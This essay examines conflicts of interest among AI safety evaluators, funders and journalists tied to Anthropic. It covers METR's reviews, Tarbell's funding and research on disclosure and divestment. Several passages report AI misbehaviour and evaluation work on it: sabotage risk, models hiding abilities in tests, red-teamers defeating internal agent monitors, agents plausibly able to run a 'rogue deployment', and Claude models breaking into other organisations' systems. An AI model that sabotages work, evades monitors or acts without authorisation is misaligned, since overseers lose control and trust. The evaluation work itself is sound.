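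These terms are better for METR than the ones the companies first wanted. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, has less freedom than METR because it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. For now, a favourable review from SecureBio should count for less than one from METR, since an unfavourable one might not have been published.

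Anthropic compared its evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks but admitted that the comparison was imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The main difference is that a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners. Experts told Reuters they were concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own reviewers. A company could invite the evaluator it expected to be more lenient, and that evaluator might be entirely honest and not know why it was chosen.

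### Colleagues, housemates and spouses

METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit of Amodei's former housemate Paul Christiano, and became a separate organisation in 2023. Christiano's wife, Ajeya Cotra, is now on METR's technical staff. Between them, they have had roles at METR, Open Philanthropy and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, though not all at the same time.

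The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) listed several of these ties, along with Barnes's closeness to effective altruism at university, and concluded that they created opportunities for bias, "fraud, and corruption". It offered no evidence of fraud or corruption, but bias is a reasonable concern. Many of the people who now evaluate AI companies came from effective altruism, which Amodei joined when it was tiny. The post *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* notes that he was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give at least a tenth of one's income to effective charities.

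The connections continue today. In early 2026 nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. A METR researcher at such an event might meet a future employer, a former housemate and staff from the company she will report on next.

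METR also has an intellectual stake in Anthropic's approach to safety. In September 2023 it published the basic components of responsible scaling policies, under which developers promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. Anthropic adopted such a policy that year, and many other developers have followed. When METR examines how Anthropic assesses risk, it is partly judging whether its own idea works. People tend to favor their own ideas, and rules about donations would not address that bias.

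One practical defence of the overlap is that very few people know how to tell whether an AI model is hiding its abilities during a test, and most of them have spent years in this community. An evaluator who had never met anyone at Anthropic might be more detached but also easier to fool. METR keeps its team of six inside Anthropic separate from its other researchers, including those working with the company on different projects. This separation does more to protect secrets than judgement, since the six still spend their days with Anthropic's staff, whom the company encourages to treat them as colleagues.

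By the definitions used for the donors, METR has a conflict of interest, though a moderate one. It has a duty to report accurately, but it also has reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic, which come far more from access and personal relationships than from Moskovitz's shares. METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in its assessments.

### What METR has found

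Readers can also judge METR's independence by its work. From October 2025 to early November 2026 it published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, one pre-release evaluation of a Claude model and one test of the company's internal monitoring. Its published work on the models and systems of OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, was less extensive in the same period.

Some of the results were favorable to Anthropic. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined the company's argument about whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might deliberately undermine human work. METR thought the report generally presented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved it in places. METR had said the same about an earlier version of the report, dated 11 February. Anthropic gave METR unredacted copies for both reviews, so METR could see material withheld from the public.

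In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor AI agents working inside Anthropic for signs of misbehaviour, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR reported publicly that it had found them, though Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and would probably have preferred to keep this quiet.

METR's Frontier Risk Report was more alarming. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that the companies' AI agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small "rogue deployment", which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains as a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge. Anthropic's leaders cannot have wanted to hear that, but the finding covered three competitors too, so it gave customers no reason to leave Anthropic for one of them.

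A better comparison came in October 2026, when one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system and also found a number of new vulnerabilities. The most obvious result favouritism might have produced, a pass for Anthropic's system and a failure for OpenAI's, did not occur.

But two similar results can't rule out subtler favouritism. Suppose Anthropic's system had 20 serious weaknesses and OpenAI's had 10, and METR reported eight at each company. The results would look even-handed, but METR would have missed more than half of the weaknesses at Anthropic and only a fifth of those at OpenAI. Nobody knows how many weaknesses each system really has. Bias might also affect which systems METR asks to test, how it words a summary or how quickly it believes an explanation from somebody it knows.

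Counting welcome and unwelcome findings is even less informative, because an honest evaluator of a careful company should produce mostly welcome ones, and a biased evaluator might include some criticism to be believed. But METR has already published unfavorable findings about Anthropic and afterwards received more access, which refutes the claim that it can't risk publishing anything bad about the company.

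Bass also accuses METR of two opposite biases. He argues that it has to protect Anthropic, which would lead it to play down risks, and that it profits from fear of AI, which would lead it to exaggerate them. A mild review would fit the first claim and a frightening report would fit the second, so METR's results can't be evidence for his theory unless he says in advance which bias should be stronger in which kind of report.

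METR's investigation of break-ins by Claude models may provide a clearer test. In the week before Bass's post, Anthropic announced an eight-week agreement for METR to investigate four cases in which the models had broken into other organisations' systems. Outsiders already know that the break-ins happened, and the affected organisations know some of the details, so somebody might be able to point out anything embarrassing that METR left out.

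### Does Tarbell's money shape its journalism?

Bass's chain is much stronger for the Tarbell Center, which pays for fellowships that place reporters in newsrooms and publishes Transformer, an outlet on AI policy. Protos found two direct grants to Tarbell, totaling $3.7 million, in Coefficient Giving's records. Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient Giving had supplied most of its funding as of 2025, but says it gives donors no control over its reporting.

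Even if that is true, the funder may still have some influence. A donor who pays for more reporters on AI safety will get more articles on AI safety, even without reading a draft. Tarbell also chooses the fellows, and people who already worry about AI are probably more likely to apply. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* observed that negative headlines about AI often match the concerns of effective altruists. However, it also found positive stories among the fellows' work and pointed out that negative headlines attract far more readers. A newsroom without donors would therefore also have reason to print frightening stories about AI.

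Bass wrote that Tarbell "publishes" articles in The Verge, Science and Time. Those outlets have their own editors, who can reject a story or ask for another source, so his account would be right only if all of them let one small charity set their tone.

Transformer is a harder test because it is owned by Tarbell and funded mainly by Coefficient Giving. Its article about Anthropic employees' donations disclosed both ties, and also that a man it quoted and a grantmaker it described had given money to Tarbell. The article then reported that Anthropic's wealth might bias the whole field, and quoted Holly Elmore of the campaign group PauseAI US, who accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Transformer therefore published an accusation against its main funder, in an article that could also have annoyed its most likely future donors.

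One article does not establish a track record, and Transformer may have felt it had to cover the accusation because its readers had already seen it. The article's disclosures were good, but it is unclear whether all the newsrooms that host Tarbell fellows disclose as much. If a disclosure in Time named only Tarbell, most readers would not learn from it that Tarbell's largest donor was Coefficient Giving, or that the couple behind Coefficient Giving had moved Anthropic shares into a nonprofit.

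Tarbell does depend on Coefficient Giving for funding, but there is little sign that this has produced coverage favourable to Anthropic, as opposed to coverage that takes the dangers of AI seriously.

### The founders' $113 billion

So far, Facebook money has paid for much more of this work than Anthropic money, but that may soon change. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. They hold about 1.70 billion shares, which were worth about $141 billion at the listing's offer price of $83, so the pledge came to about $113 billion. Earlier in the year, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer had put the pledge at $37.8 billion.

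At the offer price, the founders' pledge is worth about 16 times the roughly $7 billion that Coefficient Giving, the field's largest grantmaker, has directed so far. If Coefficient Giving grows as Berger expects, it will give about $2.25 billion next year. At that rate, the pledged money would last about 50 years.

The pledge is not legally binding, and its value changes with the share price. If Anthropic were worth $1 trillion instead of $1.5 trillion, the pledge would be worth about $75 billion. Not all of it will go to AI safety, since the founders may prefer global health, animal welfare or universities. But if only 5 percent did, that would be $5.6 billion at the offer price, nearly 80 times what METR raised in the six months to August.

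Amodei, his co-founder Jack Clark and the Anthropic researcher Amanda Askell have all signed the Giving What We Can pledge to donate part of their income, and dozens or even hundreds of their colleagues probably have too, according to Transformer. One Effective Altruism Forum user guessed that founders, staff and sympathetic investors together intend to give between $100 billion and $200 billion. If they gave AI safety a modest part of even the low end of that rough range, people with Anthropic shares would be the field's largest source of money.

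### How could a future grant soften criticism?

This money can influence a group without anyone making a threat. For example, a small nonprofit with a budget of $4 million a year might have written a harsh report on Anthropic. Its director thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a group of Anthropic employees will give the nonprofit $10 million next year, and she fears that publishing the report unchanged would cut that chance to 10 percent. By her estimates, publishing would reduce the expected donation by $2 million, half the nonprofit's annual budget. She might publish anyway, or she might sincerely decide that one section needs more evidence and hold it back until spring.

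Her fear is enough to change the wording, even if the employees know nothing about the report or would admire her for it. The same calculation affects what organisations choose to study, which is harder for an outsider to notice than a softened sentence because the report was never written.

Anthropic's own staff have seen the problem. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy of February 2026 recommends that AI developers have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires that reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on that version, wrote that many Anthropic employees are socially part of the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might become reviewers. A nonprofit hoping for those donations would own no shares, but it would have a reason to want Anthropic's employees to be wealthy and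 to stay on good terms with them.

Several people on the Effective Altruism Forum expect the money to be biased. One wrote that it would be strongly pro-Anthropic. Another predicted that donors from the AI industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them" and would favour charities that suited their interests. Transformer said it was reasonable to suspect that little of the money would reach PauseAI, Evitable or MIRI, among the groups most opposed to building more powerful AI. Another contributor asked what would happen if donations from one company's employees became the main income of the organisations meant to oversee it.

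In a few years, outsiders will be able to check Transformer's suspicion by looking at who received grants, but the grants alone may not show donors' motives. An Anthropic employee who gives nothing to PauseAI may be protecting her shares, or she may think street protests don't work. Her choice to work at Anthropic suggests she believes a safety-minded company should build powerful AI, so she would probably disagree with PauseAI even if she owned no shares. Either way, groups that accept Anthropic's strategy would grow faster than groups that reject it.

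Tallinn is the best counterexample, since he still holds his shares and still supports Anthropic's opponents. But he had firm opinions of his own long before he invested. A young engineer who became rich at Anthropic and learned most of what she knows about AI risk from her colleagues there may give differently.

The new money could also make some groups more independent. An organisation that now relies on Coefficient Giving might replace one powerful funder with 50 smaller ones, and could then risk offending any one of them. It would still be exposed to a fall in Anthropic's share price, because all 50 would own the same asset. One forum participant pointed to the OpenAI Foundation as another source of money. The foundation is worth roughly $220 billion, and its wealth depends on its stake of about a quarter of OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic. A group funded by both sides would have less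 reason to avoid criticising either company, though it might still hesitate to say that neither should be building its AI systems.

Money that charities have already received is safer. When FTX collapsed, its bankruptcy lawyers demanded that charities return some of its grants because the money had come from fraud. Jeff Kaufman, a director at SecureBio, told Transformer that nobody could reclaim gifts from Anthropic staff this way, even if the whole AI industry collapsed, because the staff had earned their shares legitimately. A charity with several years' funding in the bank would therefore survive Anthropic's failure, contrary to what Bass assumed, and its main concern would be getting its next grant.

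Kaufman had also written on the forum about how the expected donations should affect his own giving. He reasoned that if a great deal of money will reach the same charities next year, a dollar is worth more to them now. He does not run SecureBio's review of Anthropic, and he was discussing gifts he would make, not gifts he hoped to get. But his post shows how early people in the field began to plan around Anthropic's listing. In February, Sam Anschell of Coefficient Giving advised organisations to expect more press attention and to invest in "high-integrity conduct" before the money arrived.

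METR has gone further than most by refusing gifts from employees of AI companies, which rules out the founders for as long as they stay at Anthropic. The rule seems to allow gifts from former employees who have kept their shares and from outside investors such as Tallinn, since it mentions neither group. It is also unclear how METR applies the rule to pooled funds, where many people contribute and the fund's own staff choose the grants. Transformer named Longview Philanthropy and the Astralis Foundation as likely recipients of Anthropic employees' donations, and both already support METR. Unless they keep those donations separate, Anthropic money could reach METR without any employee directing it there.

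## Which remedies work: disclosure, recusal or giving up the money?

Karnofsky disclosed his wife's shares, Muehlhauser resigned from a board, and Moskovitz and Hendrycks gave up their own shares. How much each step achieved depends on how a private interest affects judgement. Most of the research suggests that it can bias people without their intending it, so even honest people may need a remedy.

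Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that the best treatment is usually uncertain, so a doctor who sincerely puts patients first can still conclude that the profitable drug is probably the right one. They say people misunderstand conflicts of interest when they picture a doctor who knowingly prescribes a worse drug for money. AI policy has even fewer clear cases. A donor with Anthropic shares who compares two safety bills can't look up which one would work, so his financial interest can easily affect his answer without his noticing.

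### What medicine has found

The best evidence comes from drug research, where thousands of studies have named their funders. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. Industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). So if 50 of every 100 independently funded studies found a product effective, about 64 of every 100 industry-funded ones would. Little can be concluded about side effects, because only four papers covered them and their results varied too much.

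Sloppy methods do not explain the gap. The reviewers found no difference between industry-funded and other studies in how they assigned patients to treatments, concealed the assignments, followed patients up and reported outcomes. Industry-funded studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment, but their conclusions agreed with their results less often. A study can therefore pass every standard check and still favor the sponsor, perhaps because it was designed around an easy question or sums up mixed results generously.

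The review is limited evidence of unconscious bias. Companies may pay mainly for trials of products they expect to succeed, which would explain some of the gap without any bias. Where bias did occur, the figures don't show whether it was self-deception or deliberate spin. The pattern has persisted, though. Among the most cited industry-sponsored trials of 2019 to 2022, 92 percent of those with only industry money favoured the sponsor, against 80 percent of those with mixed funding, according to *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*.

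A safety group's policy paper is more like a medical guideline or an opinion piece than a drug trial. In *Conflicts of interest in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces*, Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020) found that writers with financial conflicts recommended drugs and devices more often. *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* gives the combined result of 21 studies as 1.26 times as often (interval 1.09 to 1.44). *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* gives an interval of 0.93 to 1.69 for guidelines alone, so there could be no effect in guidelines. Nejstgaard and colleagues also warned that writers with conflicts may have differed from the rest in other ways, and they were uncertain whether non-financial conflicts affected recommendations.

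These findings apply best to an evaluator paid by the company it evaluates, and less well to Moskovitz. A drug company knows which result it wants, but a shareholder in Anthropic could not be sure which version of SB 1047 to hope for, and that uncertainty probably weakens the bias.

### Can disclosure make advice worse?

Disclosure is the cheapest remedy, and nearly everyone in these disputes has used it. In theory, it lets listeners discount what they hear. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) and found that disclosure could backfire. Cain describes the experiment in detail in a dissertation with the same title.

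The 147 participants, all students, tried to value six jars of coins, which held $18.16 on average. Half were guessers, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. The others were advisers, who could examine each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and sent the guessers a suggested value. Guessers always earned more for accuracy, as did some advisers. The other advisers earned more if the guesser guessed too high. The experimenters told some guessers about this incentive and kept it from the rest.

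| How the adviser earned money | Average advice | Average guess | Average size of the guesser's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| From accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
| From high guesses, guesser not told | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| From high guesses, guesser told | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

Advisers whose conflict was disclosed inflated their advice by about $7 over their own private estimates, compared with about $3 when it was hidden. Guessers discounted the advice more when they knew of the conflict, but not enough to offset the extra inflation. The average guess in the last row is close to the true value only because people tend to undervalue jars of coins and the inflated advice raised their guesses. Individual guesses were more scattered with disclosure, and the typical error was larger. Guessers earned $1.25 a round with disclosure and $1.59 without, a difference that fell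 just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Cain and his colleagues suggest two reasons why the advisers exaggerated more. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may inflate it to compensate. She may also feel freer to mislead someone who has had fair warning.

A second experiment, with 261 people and real houses in Pittsburgh, addressed the problem of undervalued jars. Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested an average price of $236,137 when their conflict was undisclosed and $255,394 when they had to disclose it in handwriting. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000. A later replication again found more biased advice after disclosure, but little or no clear effect on how accurately listeners guessed.

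Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, describe an experiment in which advisers gained if people chose the worse of two prize draws. Of those who received the bad advice, 52 percent followed it when they did not know about the conflict and 81 percent when the adviser disclosed it. Those who were told trusted the advice less but felt that refusing it would amount to an accusation. The pressure fell when they could decide in private or when somebody else told them about the conflict.

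### When does disclosure help?

In other researchers' experiments, disclosure reduced bias if listeners could punish bad advice or if advisers had a reputation to protect. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure could raise or lower bias, depending on whether advisers thought their profession expected them to put clients first. Cain and Banker reply that several of these experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. Cain helped run the original experiment and has a professional interest in defending it, but the objection applies well to AI policy. If a fellow recommends a weak audit rule, years may pass before anyone can tell whether the advice was bad, let alone whether the funder's shares influenced it.

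*Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) is more useful to donors because it also tested disclosure when advisers could avoid the conflict. In the first experiment they could not avoid it, and disclosure again made their advice worse. The researchers then let advisers choose between a conflicted payment scheme and an honest one. When the choice stayed secret, 63 percent took the conflicted scheme. When they had to disclose it, only 33 percent did, and the advice became much more accurate on average. In a third experiment, with university alumni, the figures were 39 percent and 16 percent. Voluntary disclosure worked nearly as well, provided that the listener could see when an adviser had declined to disclose.

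Donors and advocates are in the same position as those later advisers, because nobody forces them to own shares in an AI company. Hendrycks and Moskovitz both gave up their shares after the press wrote about them. Publicity may have done more good by making the shares uncomfortable to own than by helping legislators correct for the conflict of interest. Karnofsky's conflict came from his marriage, so he could not give it up as easily. In his case, disclosure could help only by making his listeners more careful, which is harder to achieve.

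Even expert listeners probably don't do this well. Maderer (2019) reports in *Study*, a Carnegie Mellon University news release, that authors' disclosures had no effect on reviewers' recommendations at medical and science journals. In *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*, Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021) mailed disclosures to patients and found that the letters informed them but did not reliably change their decisions.

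Legislators have some advantages over the guessers in these experiments, because they can decide in private and they hear from opponents. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people did discount conflicted advice when they received unbiased advice at the same time and knew which was which. In the fight over SB 1047, though, much of the opposing advice came from Andreessen Horowitz and other investors with interests of their own, so a senator who discounted both sides would still have needed another source of advice.

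### Open Philanthropy's rules

Open Philanthropy published a summary of its internal conflict policy, which applied to all staff and was strictest for grant investigators. Investigators had to keep a list of relationships and financial interests that might overlap with the grants they handled. The list covered relatives, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, mentors, mentees, and anyone who supported them financially. Investigators had to update it at least once a year and tell their manager and any other approver about a conflict before an investigation began.

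The legal team reviewed the lists with the organisation's leaders and drew up a second list of "material conflicts" that the investigator had to act on. The lightest step was to tell the other approvers about the conflict. A more serious conflict could require an independent reviewer or full recusal. The choice depended on how strong the conflict was, how likely it was to cause bias or look unfair, and whether anyone else could do the review.

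Staff also had to report gifts worth more than $50 that they could not politely refuse, get approval for outside pay, and avoid trading in companies on a restricted list. Failing to disclose a conflict could count against an employee, but disclosing too much never would.

The summary required no public disclosure of any conflict, set no point at which recusal became automatic, and did not mention the holdings of the donors whose money the staff gave away. An investigator with a few thousand dollars in a restricted company faced a trading ban, but the policy did not cover any stake Moskovitz might hold in Anthropic. By contrast, Margaret A. Cargill Philanthropies' *Conflict of Interest Policy* binds directors and advisers appointed by the board as well as employees.

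Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* keeps most of this. The main addition is a section that discourages staff from sitting on nonprofit boards, especially those of grantees, because directors owe loyalty to the nonprofit, and suggests they act as board observers instead. Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board is the kind of arrangement this section discourages. The wording on recusal is slightly softer, since the legal team now "recommends" measures where it used to list required steps, although the policy still refers to required steps elsewhere. The policy still does not cover public disclosure or the donors' own shares.

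The policy is reasonable for a programme officer whose friend applies for a grant. But it depends heavily on the judgement of the legal team and the leadership, so it is weakest when a leader has the conflict, as Karnofsky did from 2021 until his leave.

### What the law asks of others

US rules are stricter for scientists who take federal health money. The regulation on objectivity in research, revised in 2011, requires them to tell their institution about significant financial interests related to their work, including those of a spouse or dependent child. Any shares in a private company count, and the threshold for a listed company is generally $5,000. The institution must then manage the conflict, which "can include reducing or eliminating" it, according to *Financial Conflict of Interest Policy for PHS funded contracts*, and must make certain conflicts public. If Karnofsky's safety research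 had been medical research on a federal grant, his wife's Anthropic shares would have been far over the limit.

Sacks's waivers were from section 208 of title 18, a conflict-of-interest law that federal officials can go to prison for breaking. It covers the financial interests of the official, a spouse, a prospective employer with whom the official is negotiating, and any organisation the official serves as a director or trustee. By that last standard, a donor who gave his shares to a foundation and sat on its board would still have an interest in them.

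The statute does not cover Congress, where several of the Horizon fellows worked, or private philanthropy. Even in a federal agency, it would take into account a fellow's employer but not the investments of a donor two steps removed from that employer.

Congress wrote the tax rules for private foundations to stop donors from spending a foundation's money on themselves or using the foundation to control a company. Self-dealing rules penalise most sales, loans and payments between a foundation and its insiders, such as its main donors and their families. A grant to an independent think tank is not a deal with an insider, and if the think tank's work raises the value of the donor's shares, the law generally treats that as an incidental benefit. Foundations also face limits on paying for lobbying, but they can fund research and fellowships.

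A separate rule limits business holdings. A foundation and its insiders together may generally own up to 20 percent of a company's voting stock, and a foundation that owns no more than 2 percent normally complies however much the insiders own. Forbes estimates that the stake Moskovitz and Tuna gave away was at most 0.8 percent. If a private foundation received it, the foundation is allowed to keep it indefinitely, even while its grantees campaign for laws that affect the company.

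That limit is a sensible safeguard against control, because nobody can run Anthropic with 0.8 percent of it, but it is a poor one against bias because it ignores how much of the foundation's wealth the stake represents. A foundation could lose a 2 percent stake in a small bakery chain with little effect on its budget, whereas the value of 0.8 percent of Anthropic could determine how many grants it can afford.

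### What each remedy removes

| Remedy | Example | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Karnofsky on his wife's shares | The secrecy | The whole interest |
| Change of role | Karnofsky's move to Carnegie | Formal power over grants | The family's shares, and his influence as an expert |
| Resignation | Muehlhauser leaves Anthropic's board | His duty to the company | Friendships and opinions formed there |
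| Transfer to charity | Moskovitz and Tuna's shares | Private profit from a rise in the price | A charity whose budget depends on the price |
| Full divestment | Hendrycks's Gray Swan shares | Any further gain from the price | Professional ties to the company |

The table omits recusal because there is no public record of any of these people standing aside from a particular decision. Recusal works poorly for someone at the top of an organization, because the colleague who takes over the decision still reports to them and can usually guess what they want. It hardly works for a donor like Tallinn, who would have to recuse himself from the whole subject because almost any serious AI law would affect the value of his shares.

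Transferring the shares to charity solves only half the problem, because the charity's budget then depends on their value. Suppose a foundation with $10 billion in ordinary investments receives $8 billion of shares in an AI company. Its founders can no longer spend the $8 billion on themselves. The foundation gives away 5 percent of its assets each year, or $900 million. If one of its grantees campaigns successfully for a long halt to AI development and the shares lose a quarter of their value, the foundation loses $2 billion and has $100 million less to give away each year. The staff know this when they decide whether to fund the campaign, which gives them a reason to refuse.

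If the foundation sold the shares and bought a broad mix of investments, the halt would cost it far less. Selling therefore deals with the budget in a way that the transfer alone does not. Universities have recognised the problem for longer than AI funders have. Tufts University's *Conflict of Interest Policy* has a separate part for conflicts that come from the university's own financial relationships rather than its staff's. Coefficient Giving advises on the grants, but its summary contains nothing similar.

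### The price of stricter rules

Strict rules can exclude much of the expertise in a small field. If only five people can judge a proposal on AI deception and four of them have worked with the applicant, a rule that excludes all four leaves the decision to one person, who may be wrong. Open Philanthropy's policy allowed for this by making the availability of other reviewers a factor. But this is a much better reason to permit friendships and old jobs than to permit shares, because experts can give up shares and keep their expertise. Hendrycks knew as much about testing AI models after he gave up his stake as before. The medical evidence is also clearer for money than for personal ties, so a funder could sensibly be strict about shares and more flexible about acquaintances.

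Owners who sell also lose their votes, as Karnofsky pointed out when people asked about his wife's shares. Before the listing, a safety-minded investor might have hoped to influence the company by voting. The founders' special share can now outvote everyone else, so an outside holder with 1 percent gives up very little influence by selling.

The largest possible cost of forcing every AI safety donor to sell early is the money charities would lose. If Moskovitz and Tuna had sold their shares in January 2025 instead of giving them away, a 0.8 percent stake would have brought in roughly $11.5 billion less than it was worth at the offer price. That difference is more than Coefficient Giving has directed to all causes since 2014.

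That calculation relies on hindsight. In January 2025 Anthropic was one unprofitable company among several, and a sale would have protected the money if the company had failed. A charity that keeps the shares because they might rise again is betting on the industry it hopes to restrain. It could instead sell gradually, committing in advance to sell a fixed number of shares each month, whatever the price and whatever its grantees were campaigning for. This was hard while Anthropic was private, because each sale needed a willing buyer and often the company's consent. An ordinary broker can handle the sales once any lock-up on the shares ends.
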